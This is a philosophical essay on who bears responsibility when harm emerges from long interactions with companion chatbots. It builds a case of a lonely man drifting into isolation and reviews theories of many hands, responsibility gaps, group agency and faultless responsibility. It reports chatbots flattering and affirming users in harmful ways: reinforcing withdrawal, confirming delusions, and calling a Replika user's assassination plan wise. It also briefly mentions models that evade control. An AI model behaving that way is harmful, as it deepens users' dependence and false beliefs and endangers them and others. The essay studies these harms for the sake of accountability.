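# Who is responsible when an AI harm comes from the interaction and not from any one actor

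## What it means for a harm to come from an interaction

Many people use conversational AI systems as companions, advisers and confidants, and some of the harms linked to these systems build up over months of ordinary exchanges. A person may gradually come to depend on a chatbot, or become more convinced of something false after long conversations with one. Often no single message looks wrong, and neither the user nor any company seems to have done anything seriously bad. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about who is responsible for such harms. Some think that nobody may be responsible, while others think somebody usually is, but that the number of people involved, or talk of unpredictable machines, makes the responsible party hard to see.

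In a hypothetical case, a man in his fifties who lives alone starts talking every night to a companion app, a chatbot for friendly conversation. The company that offers the app (the deployer) licensed the underlying language model from another company (the developer), which had tuned the model on user ratings so that replies people liked became more common. The deployer added a memory feature, which stores what the man writes and feeds it into later chats. In the first month he mentions that a friend forgot his birthday, and the app replies with sympathy. In the third month he is unsure about going to a dinner, and the app, with the birthday in its memory, agrees that an evening in sounds restful. His friends notice the cancellations and assume he wants some peace, so they call less, and then hardly at all. After six months he has withdrawn from everyone.

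Each step looks reasonable. Most people would offer sympathy over a forgotten birthday. Ratings are an ordinary way to find out what users want, and a companion that forgot everything overnight would be a poor one. When a man keeps saying no and his friends stop pressing him, they are respecting his wishes as far as they can tell.

The interaction structure ties the steps together. It is the pattern of who responds to whom, and with what memory, incentives and ways out. It is distinct from the character or conduct of any participant, so a different lonely man with different friends would enter the same structure. The app responds to the man every night and never to his friends. Its memory carries his complaints into later conversations. Ratings reward the reply he likes at the moment he reads it, and nothing in the system registers a missed dinner. He can leave at any time by closing the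 app, but each month he has less to leave it for.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes reported chatbot harms in similar terms. The individual outputs were "fluent, warm, and locally appropriate", and the harm lay in what the sequence did to the user's beliefs, attachments and capacity to act. The paper treats the probability of harm as a property of a configuration with four elements: the user's condition, the content of the talk, the direction the relationship is taking, and the technical and institutional setting, which includes persistent memory and engagement incentives. Its argument is ethical and draws on reported cases, so it does not establish how often the pattern occurs. Interaction structure is narrower than this configuration because it leaves out the user's condition. That helps with questions of responsibility, because a company decides on memory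 and incentives in advance for all users but does not decide whether a particular user is grieving.

### Three spirals

The man is in a dependency spiral, a loop in which using an AI system weakens a person's alternatives, which leads to more use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a loop is hard to spot from single messages because one supportive reply may be fine, while a long run of replies that reinforce withdrawal may not be. When people take factual advice from a machine, overreliance is fairly easy to identify because the person accepted a wrong output. There is no equivalent sign when people seek comfort, so the paper defines emotional overreliance by its qualities (compulsive, exclusive, or eroding the person's autonomy). It records harm separately, because a person can rely heavily on a companion and come to no harm. In the chats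 coded for the study, signs of overreliance were far more common than visible harm.

*Affective AI Safety* (2026) adds a mechanism that would make the loop harder to leave. Human relationships involve friction, misunderstanding and repair. Designers of companion systems typically try to minimise these, so someone used to such a system may lose the capacities that human relationships require. The paper also includes harms to third parties. In the constructed case, the friends contributed to the man's isolation and were also harmed by it, because they lost a friend.

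A belief spiral is a loop in which a user and a chatbot each strengthen a false belief expressed in the other's messages. Suppose the man writes that his friends have been talking about him behind his back, and the app replies that it makes sense to feel that way. A week later he treats that reply as agreement, the memory feature supplies his suspicion as background, and the app then responds as if it were true. Xu and colleagues describe how small affirmations accumulate and make a delusional system more coherent.

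In a mistrust spiral, each side becomes more guarded in response to the other. The man mentions a dark thought, and the system gives him a helpline number and changes the subject. After that he words things carefully. The system now has less information, so the deployer tightens its filters, and he becomes more careful still. Direct evidence is harder to find for the whole loop than for its parts, though Xu and colleagues observe that users learn which disclosures trigger restrictions.

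### What "responsible" can mean

To say that someone is responsible for the man's isolation can mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Those are the senses that matter here, with small changes of wording.

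Causal responsibility means only that someone's conduct was a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Nearly everyone in the constructed case meets that test, including the friends, so causal responsibility does little to settle who is responsible for the harm in any further sense.

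Blameworthiness requires a fault as well as a cause. It is a form of backward-looking responsibility, or responsibility for something that has already happened. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it does not always require fault. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation even if nobody has shown that it behaved badly. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair something, whether or not one is to blame. If the deployer learns about the man in the seventh month, it may have a duty to change the app even if it did nothing wrong earlier.

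Blame has the strictest conditions. Philosophers usually name two, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) adds two that are usually assumed, the capacity to be an agent and some causal contribution. In practice, control depends on whether the person had a reasonable alternative. In the constructed case, the four conditions are met unevenly.

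| Participant | Agent? | Contributed? | Knew where things were heading? | Had a reasonable alternative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man | Yes | Yes | Dimly; he knew each cancellation but not the trend | Yes at first, less so each month |
| His friends | Yes | Yes | No; they saw only the cancellations | Yes, they could have kept calling |
| The deployer | Yes, on the prevailing view of companies | Yes | It held the usage records and had not looked | Yes |
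| The developer | Yes, on the same view | Yes | It knew what ratings reward, and nothing about him | Yes |
| The chatbot | No | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The chatbot is not responsible because it fails the first condition. Porter and colleagues take the common position that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. The other parties' excuses are mostly that they did not know. The deployer has the weakest excuse because it could have checked.

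### Many hands

Political theorists faced a version of this difficulty long before chatbots. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He argued for holding officials personally responsible, based on what each one caused and whether they acted willingly.

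Thompson's later paper, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), shows how far the personal approach can go. Much depends on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular people did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because some failures are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them, even without foreseeing which subordinate will slip. Both points apply to the companion app. Nobody decided that the man should end up alone, but somebody may well have decided that a steep rise in a user's nightly hours would not trigger a review. A competent person in that job might have foreseen that some users would cut themselves off.

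Thompson also concedes that even after we blame everyone for exactly what they did, the damage can still exceed the sum of the faults. For the future, he proposes that organisations name specific people to monitor and correct the structure, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they neglect the task. He admits the irony that this involves even more people.

Later philosophers tightened the definition. In a 2015 book quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors wrote that the problem occurs when the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals can. Thompson describes a difficulty in finding the responsible person, who may still exist. Under the stricter definition, even a thorough investigation would find no such person. In their formal work, Braham and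 van Hees call outcomes for which none of the individuals involved is responsible "responsibility voids".

The stricter definition, however, fits the constructed case badly because it needs a collective that can bear the responsibility, and a man, his friends and two companies are not an organisation. Van de Poel and his co-authors do allow for loose collections of people who share no aim but could reasonably be expected to band together to avoid a harm. It is a stretch to expect that of the man's friends and a model developer they have never heard of. The case instead fits the looser sense of many hands, in which so many people contribute that no individual can reasonably be held responsible.

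Helen Nissenbaum brought the idea to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, retell her argument (Nissenbaum is one of their number), blame requires causation and fault, and four barriers keep people from seeing one or the other, or from acting on it:

- Many hands obscure the cause. Companies develop software without anyone in charge of every decision, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail too.
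- "Bugs" obscure the fault. If everyone accepts that software has errors, each error looks like bad luck. Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, since even a good model has an expected error rate.
- The computer serves as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but intends nothing.
- Companies own software without liability for it. They claim strong property rights and disclaim responsibility in their terms of service.

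Cooper and colleagues add that companies scapegoat users by claiming they misused the product, as has happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. A companion app's deployer could likewise point out that the man could have closed the app. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the general pattern among those who build, sell, regulate and use chatbot advisers as "mutual deflection", in which each can point to the complexity of the system to reduce their own share of responsibility. Regulators have tried to counter this by giving each role its own duties, as the European Union's AI Act does. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that outside companies that supply the tools an AI agent uses often fall into none of the Act's main categories.

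These barriers mostly hide responsibility that exists. Cooper and colleagues make the same point when they call the tracing of harms through borrowed models "an addressable technical challenge". But Nissenbaum's picture fits cases in which something was faulty. In the constructed case, an investigator could have every log, contract and line of code and still find no defective part.

### The responsibility gap

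*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes a different argument, based on the machine itself. It describes cases in which nobody has enough control over a learning machine's actions to take responsibility for them. The term "responsibility gap" goes back to this paper, but in its broad sense it covers any harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the usual conditions.

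Matthias begins with the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what happens if a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions, written or understood, mark the point where control passes from maker to operator. Learning machines do not fit this rule well because they keep changing in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and causing a large financial loss. The maker can reply that the lift had altered its own settings to suit the traffic in the building, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. Engineers cannot eliminate such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make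 some. As the programmer's control shrinks, the machine's surroundings, including its users, have more influence on what it does.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but sets the point aside. Critics have taken it up. Porter argues that responsibility traces back to the people who decided to hand the task to the machine, even if they later lost control of it. Daniel Tigard, whose view *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises, goes further and denies that there is a gap. In his view, a human is responsible if the harm can be traced to them, and otherwise the demand for a culprit has no basis. This is a fair point about blame, but it leaves open who should compensate the person harmed and who should stop it happening again.

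Many hands and machine unpredictability can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse because most AI products involve both. A lone inventor could build Matthias's lift, and the responsibility gap would still exist. Thompson's government departments involved many people but no learning machines. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* holds that in current AI systems the trouble often comes from the number of human contributors and the unclear boundaries between them, and seldom from confusion about whether the machine is an agent.

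A harm that comes from an interaction can involve many hands or an unpredictable machine, but it needs only two parties that keep responding to each other. Varying the constructed case shows that neither of the other features is essential. If the app had used no learned model, only a large stock of warm replies that the deployer had read and approved one by one, its replies would have surprised no one, but the man could still have ended up alone. If one company had both trained the model and sold the app, and the man had had no friends to begin with, the loop between him and the app could still have deepened his isolation.

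### The replacement test

Two questions can help test whether a harm really lacks a responsible actor. The first is whether the harm would remain if any single participant were replaced with a careful one and nothing else changed. The second is whether anyone could have changed the structure of the interaction. A careful participant takes the precautions that can reasonably be expected in that role, given the information that comes with it and without the benefit of hindsight.

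If replacing a participant with a careful one would have prevented the harm, the actual participant probably fell short, and it only seemed that nobody was responsible. If the harm would have happened whichever participant was replaced, it comes more from the structure of the interaction than from anyone's conduct. The same test applies to the chatbot, but a chatbot is not a moral agent, so if a better one would have prevented the harm, responsibility traces back to the people who trained, chose or configured it.

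A participant can be to blame even if replacing them with a careful person would not have prevented the harm. *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on guilt and indignation, describes a man pinned under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear his cries and walk on because the weather is unpleasant. Any two of them could have lifted the beam together, but one could not, so replacing any one of the three with a careful person would not have saved him. Yet each of them ignored a cry for help for a poor reason and deserves indignation for that. Each also counts as a cause on the legal theorists' test, because any two refusals are enough to doom him and neither is enough without the other. The replacement test therefore shows whether a harm depends on a single participant, but the four conditions still determine whether that participant is to blame.

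In the companion case, the answer depends on what a careful deployer does. If ordinary care includes watching for users whose hours climb while they mention other people less, a careful deployer might have caught the pattern by the third month, which would close the responsibility gap. If ordinary care does not yet include this, the harm may still occur even when each actor is replaced with a careful one, and the structure is what needs examining. The two companies could have changed both the ratings and the memory. The man could change neither, and his friends did not know that either existed.

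To change a structure, though, someone needs both the power to change it and knowledge of what is wrong with it. Thompson warns that organisations often separate the two, so that the people who know of a defect are not the ones who can fix it. Here the developer controls how the model learns from ratings, while the deployer holds the records that would have shown a man talking to his phone every night and to nobody else.

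## Philosophical arguments: can individuals or the group be blamed?

Philosophers who think somebody must answer for a harm like the man's isolation take one of two positions. Some argue that particular people or companies still meet the ordinary conditions for blame, given what they controlled and could have known. Others hold a collective responsible, which might be a company, a team of humans and AI systems, or a loose set of people who ought to have organised themselves. The two positions overlap, because philosophers who take the first usually end up blaming a party that is itself an organised group.

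### What a company controls after release

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue, by treating the chatbot as a fictional character, that a chatbot company is in a different position from a novelist. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, but most people would hesitate to hold a novelist responsible for what readers do.

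The paper follows the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued that readers play a game of make-believe in which the text settles what is true in the story. A chatbot's replies also settle what is true, but they change with what the user writes, so the user and the system create the fiction together. Users often know they are taking part in a fiction. One woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo said she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. The paper then compares chatbots with novels and video games on four dimensions.

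| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creator's control | Complete during writing, almost none after publication | Sets the rules and story, and can patch the game later | Sets the starting personality and limits, and can change the product later, but users steer the content |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed, partly shaped by play | Adapts to each user |
| Engagement | Passive | Active within the rules | Active, with the user as co-writer |
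| Experience | Episodes with natural stopping points | Mixed, though most games have clear ways in and out | Can be continuous, at any hour |

From left to right, creators have less say over the content, but Voinea and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily make them less responsible for its effects. They apply a minimal standard under which everyone has a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. A creator's responsibility therefore depends on whether they could foresee the harm and do something about it. A novelist can do little of either, because they cannot watch readers or alter the copies readers already have. Game companies can do more. Riot Games, for instance, built systems that detect abusive behaviour among players of *League of Legends* and intervene automatically.

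A chatbot company cannot predict a given conversation, but it can see the same kinds of harm recur and change the product in response. When the company behind the companion app Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it cut back their erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies can be responsible for broadly foreseeable harms that nobody intended, even though nobody can fully control what a chatbot will produce. Responsibility depends on whether the company took reasonable steps against risks it could manage.

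The argument also concerns design. A novel has covers and chapters, and a game has loading screens, but a companion app looks like the messaging apps people use with their friends. It remembers past conversations, flatters the user, and may say it missed them yesterday. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction because it weakens the barrier between the story and the user's life. They presume that commercial incentives explain these design choices, but offer no evidence from inside the companies. Their case does not need that evidence, because a feature that predictably encourages attachment makes overreliance foreseeable whatever the motive.

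The deployer in the companion case seems to meet both conditions, since it holds the usage records and can alter the memory feature. But the man's case is harder to detect than the paper's opening cases, in which chatbots encouraged a suicide and an assassination attempt. A filter might catch messages like those, but "An evening in sounds restful" is harmless in most conversations, and Voinea and colleagues admit that monitoring tools often misread context. The deployer would have to look for a trend in the man's hours on the app, and perhaps in how often he mentions other people. The paper does recommend searching aggregate data for compulsive use and growing dependence, so its standard covers his case, though such searches would take some privacy from people who tell the app things they tell nobody else.

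The paper also treats the "AI company" as a single party, whereas in the companion case these powers are split between a developer and a deployer. The deployer still counts as responsible on this argument, because it controls the memory, the prompts for a break, and the decision to offer the app at all. Whether the developer does depends more on what it has learned from deployers and researchers about the effects of training a model on user ratings.

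### When a company can no longer say it did not know

Ignorance was the best excuse most of the participants had. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, the responsible AI consultant Alexandra Frye discusses how long that excuse lasts. Frye borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which is what people know they do not know, and opaque ignorance, which is what they cannot yet imagine. Companies already know that chatbots invent things and that users come to over-rely on them. They may not know how often this happens in their own product, but Frye argues that this conscious ignorance brings a duty to test, monitor and respond.

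Frye, drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, says that a company should be judged less harshly for harms that nobody could have foreseen. It still has duties once the harm appears, including fixing the problem quickly, being open about it and compensating people fairly. On this view, a company's blame can grow as a type of harm becomes known. The first deployer whose user withdrew from his friends, before anyone had described such a loop, might owe the man help and compensation without deserving much blame. A deployer that has read about dependency spirals and still releases its next version with the same memory feature and ratings has chosen to keep them. Voinea and colleagues' standard covers omissions as well as acts, so the company cannot excuse itself by saying that it changed nothing.

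This argument from foreseeability has a gap. A company may know that dependency spirals exist without knowing which feature causes them, or whether removing the memory would help users or only annoy them. Keeping a design is blameworthy if a reasonable alternative was available, and finding out whether one was takes experiments. The company can at least be expected to run some. Courts have their own tests of foreseeability, which do not always match the moral one.

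### Small contributions, rare harms and willing users

A manager at the deployer might accept all this and still object that the company played only a small part in one man's isolation, because he was already lonely, his friends stopped calling, and the memory feature made the difference on only a few evenings. This objection is harder to answer for individual employees, each of whom contributed only a fraction of the company's part. The survey article *Responsibility gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute and how much strong intuitions demand. By that definition, there can be a gap even when everyone is slightly to blame.

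However, making only a small contribution excuses the friends more than it excuses the company, because a friend who stops calling affects one person, while a decision about the memory feature affects every user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app has five million users and the feature causes one in 10,000 to withdraw from friends they would otherwise have kept. The company's contribution to each case may be modest, but it contributed to all 500.

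The same sum answers part of the objection that such outcomes are too rare to foresee. The company cannot know which 500 people will withdraw, but it can know that roughly that many will. Because lonely people sometimes withdraw without any app, the company must also compare its users with similar people who never installed it. If users withdrew no more often, there would be no such harm from the app to foresee. A change that spares 500 people may also make the product worse for other users, some of whom it helps. Voinea and colleagues accept that no medium can eliminate every harm. They ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, the safer alternatives and the company's incentive to keep engagement high. If it is not, they say, the company may have to delay the product or take it off the market.

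The objection that users wanted the interaction is more serious, because it concerns the man's freedom to live as he likes, and nobody made him open the app. Voinea and colleagues reply that leaky design weakens people's ability to separate fiction from reality, and that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments are especially vulnerable. This reply fits a belief spiral fairly well but fits the man's dependency less well. He never mistook the app for a person, and comments from users quoted in the paper suggest that knowing a companion is artificial does little to reduce the attachment.

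A better reply is that a person can want each step without wanting the result. Floridi (2016) argues in *Faultless responsibility* that if Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*, it does not follow that Alice means to cause *b*. The man meant to have a quiet evening on many evenings, but he never meant to lose his friends. His agreement to each chat is therefore weak evidence that he accepted the result. It would be stronger evidence if the app had shown him in the third month that his hours were climbing and he had carried on. Voinea and colleagues recommend such displays, and a deployer that offered one would have a better claim that the man was responsible for what followed.

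### Companies as agents

The arguments so far concern what a company could foresee and what care it should have taken. Voinea and colleagues explicitly treat AI companies as reasonably prudent agents. Anyone who thinks that only human beings can be blamed would have to restate these arguments as claims about managers and engineers, and each person's share of the blame would again be tiny. The case against the deployer therefore depends on the idea of a group agent, an organised group that can form aims and act on them.

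Peter French defended corporate responsibility in the 1980s by pointing to a company's internal decision structure, and Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a general theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its representations to pursue those goals. Firms, courts and states can meet this definition. List's main argument for taking group agency literally is that social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that needing a property to explain something is a provisional reason to think the property is real. We don't need to treat the people walking down a street at a given moment as a group agent to explain what they do. According to List, the same is true of workers on strike, because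 the individuals remain the agents even though they act together.

Pettit's standard example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. If the company itself was an agent, it could still be blamed.

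List argues that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members, in reply to sceptics who say that a company only does what its members do. Suppose three managers at the deployer vote on whether the memory feature harms users by cutting them off from friends. They agree that it does only if all three links in a causal chain hold.

| | Memory brings users back more often | Users who come back more often see friends less | Seeing friends less harms them | So memory harms users in this way |
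| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company settles each link by majority vote and then draws the logical conclusion, it is committed to the view that the feature harms users, which all three managers reject. If it launches the feature anyway, it acts against its own recorded judgements, while each manager has acted consistently with his. Cases like this underlie the formal results that List cites, which show that a group cannot in general stay consistent if it takes its view on each question from its members' views on that question. Real companies seldom vote this neatly, but usage data in one department and a psychologist's memo in another can together commit the company to a conclusion that no employee has drawn.

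Blame requires more than agency, since a dog is an agent but can't be blamed. Besides the usual conditions of knowledge and control, List requires the ability to make moral judgements and respond to them. A company with a compliance department can usually meet this requirement. He also treats reasonable access to information as enough for knowledge, so a deployer can meet that condition even if nobody read its usage records. In an earlier chapter, *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) held that such responsibility supports corporate liability in civil and even criminal law.

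Blaming the company does not excuse its individual members, who may also be answerable according to the part they played. List distinguishes those who carry out a group's action, those who authorise it and those who design the organisation. At the deployer, these might be the product manager who released the memory feature, the board that approved it, and whoever set up the company so that nobody had the job of looking at long-term use.

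### Groups with AI members

List extends the theory to AI. He sees a sufficiently autonomous system as an agent distinct from its makers, much as an adult is distinct from their parents. He thinks such a system could in principle meet the conditions for responsibility, though the systems of the time did not. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes full responsibility, with strict liability for owners or operators as a fallback. His examples of such settings are cars, medicine, finance and weapons. A regulator would have to decide whether companionship for lonely people also counts as high-stakes.

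A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring developers to build moral AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if the group accepting the transfer was already responsible on independent grounds. This second objection is persuasive about blame. If the deployer signs a contract to answer for everything the app does, the man has someone to pay him, but the contract does not make the company blameworthy for something that was not its fault. List's fallback of strict liability does not establish blame either, and he would probably accept that, since his aim there is to stop companies hiding behind their machines.

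Companies may soon have AI agents doing much of the work that employees do now. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks whether such a group can still be blamed. He starts from the claim that a dog that dirties the carpet is not culpable, because dogs cannot understand moral matters, and he assumes that current AI systems cannot either. A company made up of people can understand them through its members. A mixed human-AI group retains some of that capacity, but he argues that it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires humans in the right positions.

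Suppose the deployer used AI agents to read the logs, adjust the app's replies and release each update, while its human staff saw only monthly revenue. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company might not be culpable for an update that made the man more dependent, which seems to encourage companies to automate to avoid blame. But the people who set the company up this way could fully understand what they were doing, so they can be blamed for the arrangement, much as Porter traces responsibility to the decision to delegate. Storrs-Fox wants regulators and company leaders to keep humans where they can exercise judgement, and suggests that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of groups where humans can do so.

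Storrs-Fox doubts that the human staff always form a group agent of their own, so blaming them as a group may not avoid the problem. A company's left-handed employees, for example, are not a group agent, because they have no goals as left-handers and do nothing together except as part of the whole company. That would still be true if AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees.

### Blaming the man and the app together

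Even if groups can include AI systems, the man and the app together fail List's test. An observer can explain everything that happened from the man's loneliness, the model's training and the deployer's settings, without supposing that the pair wanted anything. Although they spend every evening together and their conversations produced the harm, they have no shared aim and no procedure for deciding what to do.

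Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a group may not need to be organised to be blamed. In her view, a random collection of strangers can be responsible for failing to act together when any reasonable person would see what they should do. When the right action is less obvious, they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide on one. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid builds on her case, identifying the condition for responsibility as practical knowledge of what the strangers should be doing together. He thinks this knowledge is more central to collective agency than organisation is.

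The man and the app cannot be such a collection, because the app lacks the moral knowledge that Held and Schmid require. The friends are better candidates. If two of them had talked about him, they would have found that he was cancelling on everybody. But until they talked, none of them knew that there was anything to do together, and it is demanding to blame them for not starting that conversation when they thought they were respecting his wishes. Held's argument fits the two companies better than it fits her strangers. They already have a contract, and each holds half of what is needed. Once both know that companion apps can isolate people, they also know that somebody has to connect the deployer's usage records to the developer's training. If neither sets up a way to do this, they have failed to organise, and they can be blamed for that even if neither could have solved the problem alone.

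Blaming the man and the app as a pair would also have strange results in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* records a long dispute about whether a group's responsibility can be distributed among its members. If it can, the man ends up with all of the blame for what happened to him, because the app cannot bear any. If it cannot, the blame stays with the pair, which owns nothing and has nobody to speak for it. A company can apologise through its chief executive and pay compensation from its assets, but any compensation from the pair would have to come from the man's own money. Replacing the app with its deployer would repair the idea, but the claim would then be about how to divide responsibility between a customer and a company, and no longer about blaming a group.

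### Shared thinking and shared blame

The pair looks more like a unit in a belief spiral, where the user and the chatbot develop an idea together. Osler's theory of how this happens, in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), draws on the view that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they use. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries, so the notebook serves as his memory. On Osler's account, a tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more they use and trust it and the more closely it fits them. A chatbot that remembers a user's conversations can score highly on all three.

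Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. For weeks he had discussed his plans with a Replika companion called Sarai. He believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* films, and the chatbot's replies affirmed this and called his plan wise. Osler argues that his delusion was "distributed" across him and the chatbot. Sarai served as a notebook that stored and developed the plan, and also as something close to another person, whose agreement made a private belief seem shared. She notes that psychiatrists have long observed that people often do not act on their delusions, and speculates that this apparent agreement may have helped Chail to act on his. A single case cannot establish that, particularly as the court heard that he was suffering from psychosis.

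Osler does not say who is to blame, and the theory by itself implies nothing about blame. Otto's notebook is part of his memory, but nobody blames the notebook if it contains a wrong address. In two of Osler's own examples, the thinking is spread between partners in the same way, but the blame differs because of what each partner knew and intended. When a long-married couple misremember a holiday together, each confirming the other's mistake, they share a false memory and neither has done anything wrong. When one partner deliberately distorts the other's memory, they also share a false memory, but the partner who distorted it bears all the blame.

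The theory does matter for what companies owe their users. Osler discusses a version of Otto, invented by the philosopher Robert Clowes, who keeps his favourite places in an app. The provider changes its free service, and the app starts giving him a list of popular places instead of his own. If the app was part of Otto's memory, the provider has altered his memory without telling him. A deployer that changes how a companion remembers its users is in the same position, so it has reason to take more care than the maker of an ordinary notebook. People trust these systems with their life stories, so someone who rejects the theory can still reach much the same conclusion.

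Osler doubts how much better design can help. A chatbot knows about a user's life mainly from what the user writes. If the man writes that his friends have been talking about him behind his back, the system has no way to check. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, she adds that such systems lack the experience of the world that would tell them when to push back. This makes the case against companies weaker for belief spirals than for dependency, where the evidence is in the deployer's own records. But a system that cannot check a suspicion can still avoid confirming it, and the deployer decides whether the memory feature stores the suspicion as a fact about his friends or as something he said.

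### Responsibility without fault

Floridi considers this kind of harm, which arises from actions that are each morally neutral. He argues that ordinary ethics has trouble with it because ordinary ethics looks for somebody's intention, and people's separate intentions do not combine into a shared one. If Alice intends one outcome and Bob intends another, and their actions together cause a disaster, neither of them intended the disaster. He proposes setting intention aside and looking at the state of whoever is affected.

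The method is modelled on neural networks, which learn by passing an error backwards through their layers and adjusting each connection. One identifies the harmful outcome and then the network of agents that caused it. Every agent in the network is equally and fully responsible by default, unless it can show that it was not involved. People then correct their behaviour, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable. Because Floridi does not divide responsibility into shares, the objection about small contributions does not apply.

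In the companion case, the default makes the deployer, the developer, the friends and the man himself fully responsible for his isolation. Two Dutch Supreme Court rulings that Floridi uses as illustrations suggest how to improve on that. Dutch rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the court held that when a third joins, each of the three is entirely responsible, because any of them can easily correct the violation. Another rule allowed three boats to moor side by side on a river. When a fourth tied up in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not easily move.

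In the first month the man can still put the phone down and go to dinner, like one of the cyclists. By the sixth month he is less able to stop, and his position is closer to that of the boats on the inside. The deployer can change the memory feature throughout. If responsibility follows the ability to put things right, as it does in these rulings, most of it moves from the man to the companies as the months pass. Nobody has to decide whether he was foolish in the spring to reach that conclusion.

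Floridi concedes that full responsibility without fault can be unfair, and he calls some cases of it simply tragic. He defends it in other cases on the ground that people who know in advance that everyone will answer for the outcome can restrain themselves and one another. The purpose is to prevent harm more than to punish it. This could work for companies, which follow regulations closely and can change a product in response. It is less promising for friends, because people might avoid befriending a lonely person if they would be fully responsible for his isolation. Floridi has a similar worry that some cyclists will never ride in pairs, to be on the safe side.

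So his theory is weakest as an account of blame and more plausible as a way of deciding who should change what. Iris Marion Young had already made this kind of forward-looking responsibility central to her work on structural injustice.

### The people behind the model

All these positions rely on familiar ideas about individuals and groups, which raises the question of whether AI adds anything new. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to older problems. It is a problem of many hands if one looks for responsible individuals, while giving up on individuals means accepting that collectives can be responsible agents. Which older problem it reduces to depends on how one conceives of AI agency.

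The reduction works well for the companion case, where the difficulty is either that too many people contributed or that the deployer has to count as an agent. It works less well for the adaptive lift, which has a lone inventor and no organisation behind it. A defender could reply that the passengers also contributed, because their habits trained the lift. But they only wanted to reach their floors, so counting them as contributors stretches the idea of many hands a long way.

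The reply is much more natural for language models, however. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that training combines the judgements of many people into a single set of weights. He names four main sources of a model's conduct: the people who produced its data, those who ranked its outputs, those who wrote its guiding principles, and those who set the thresholds for extra safeguards. He compares the result to a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars long after the engineer has left. When a model fails, only the model is visible, which makes it an easy scapegoat.

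Singhal writes about developers' frameworks for severe risks, such as models that evade control, but the argument also applies to companions. The sympathetic reply that encouraged the man to stay at home reflects the preferences of many users who rated similar replies highly. In most institutions, several people review an important judgement, and one can catch another's mistake. But when those preferences are combined in one model, every copy has the same flaw, so a slight tendency to agree affects all of its users at once.

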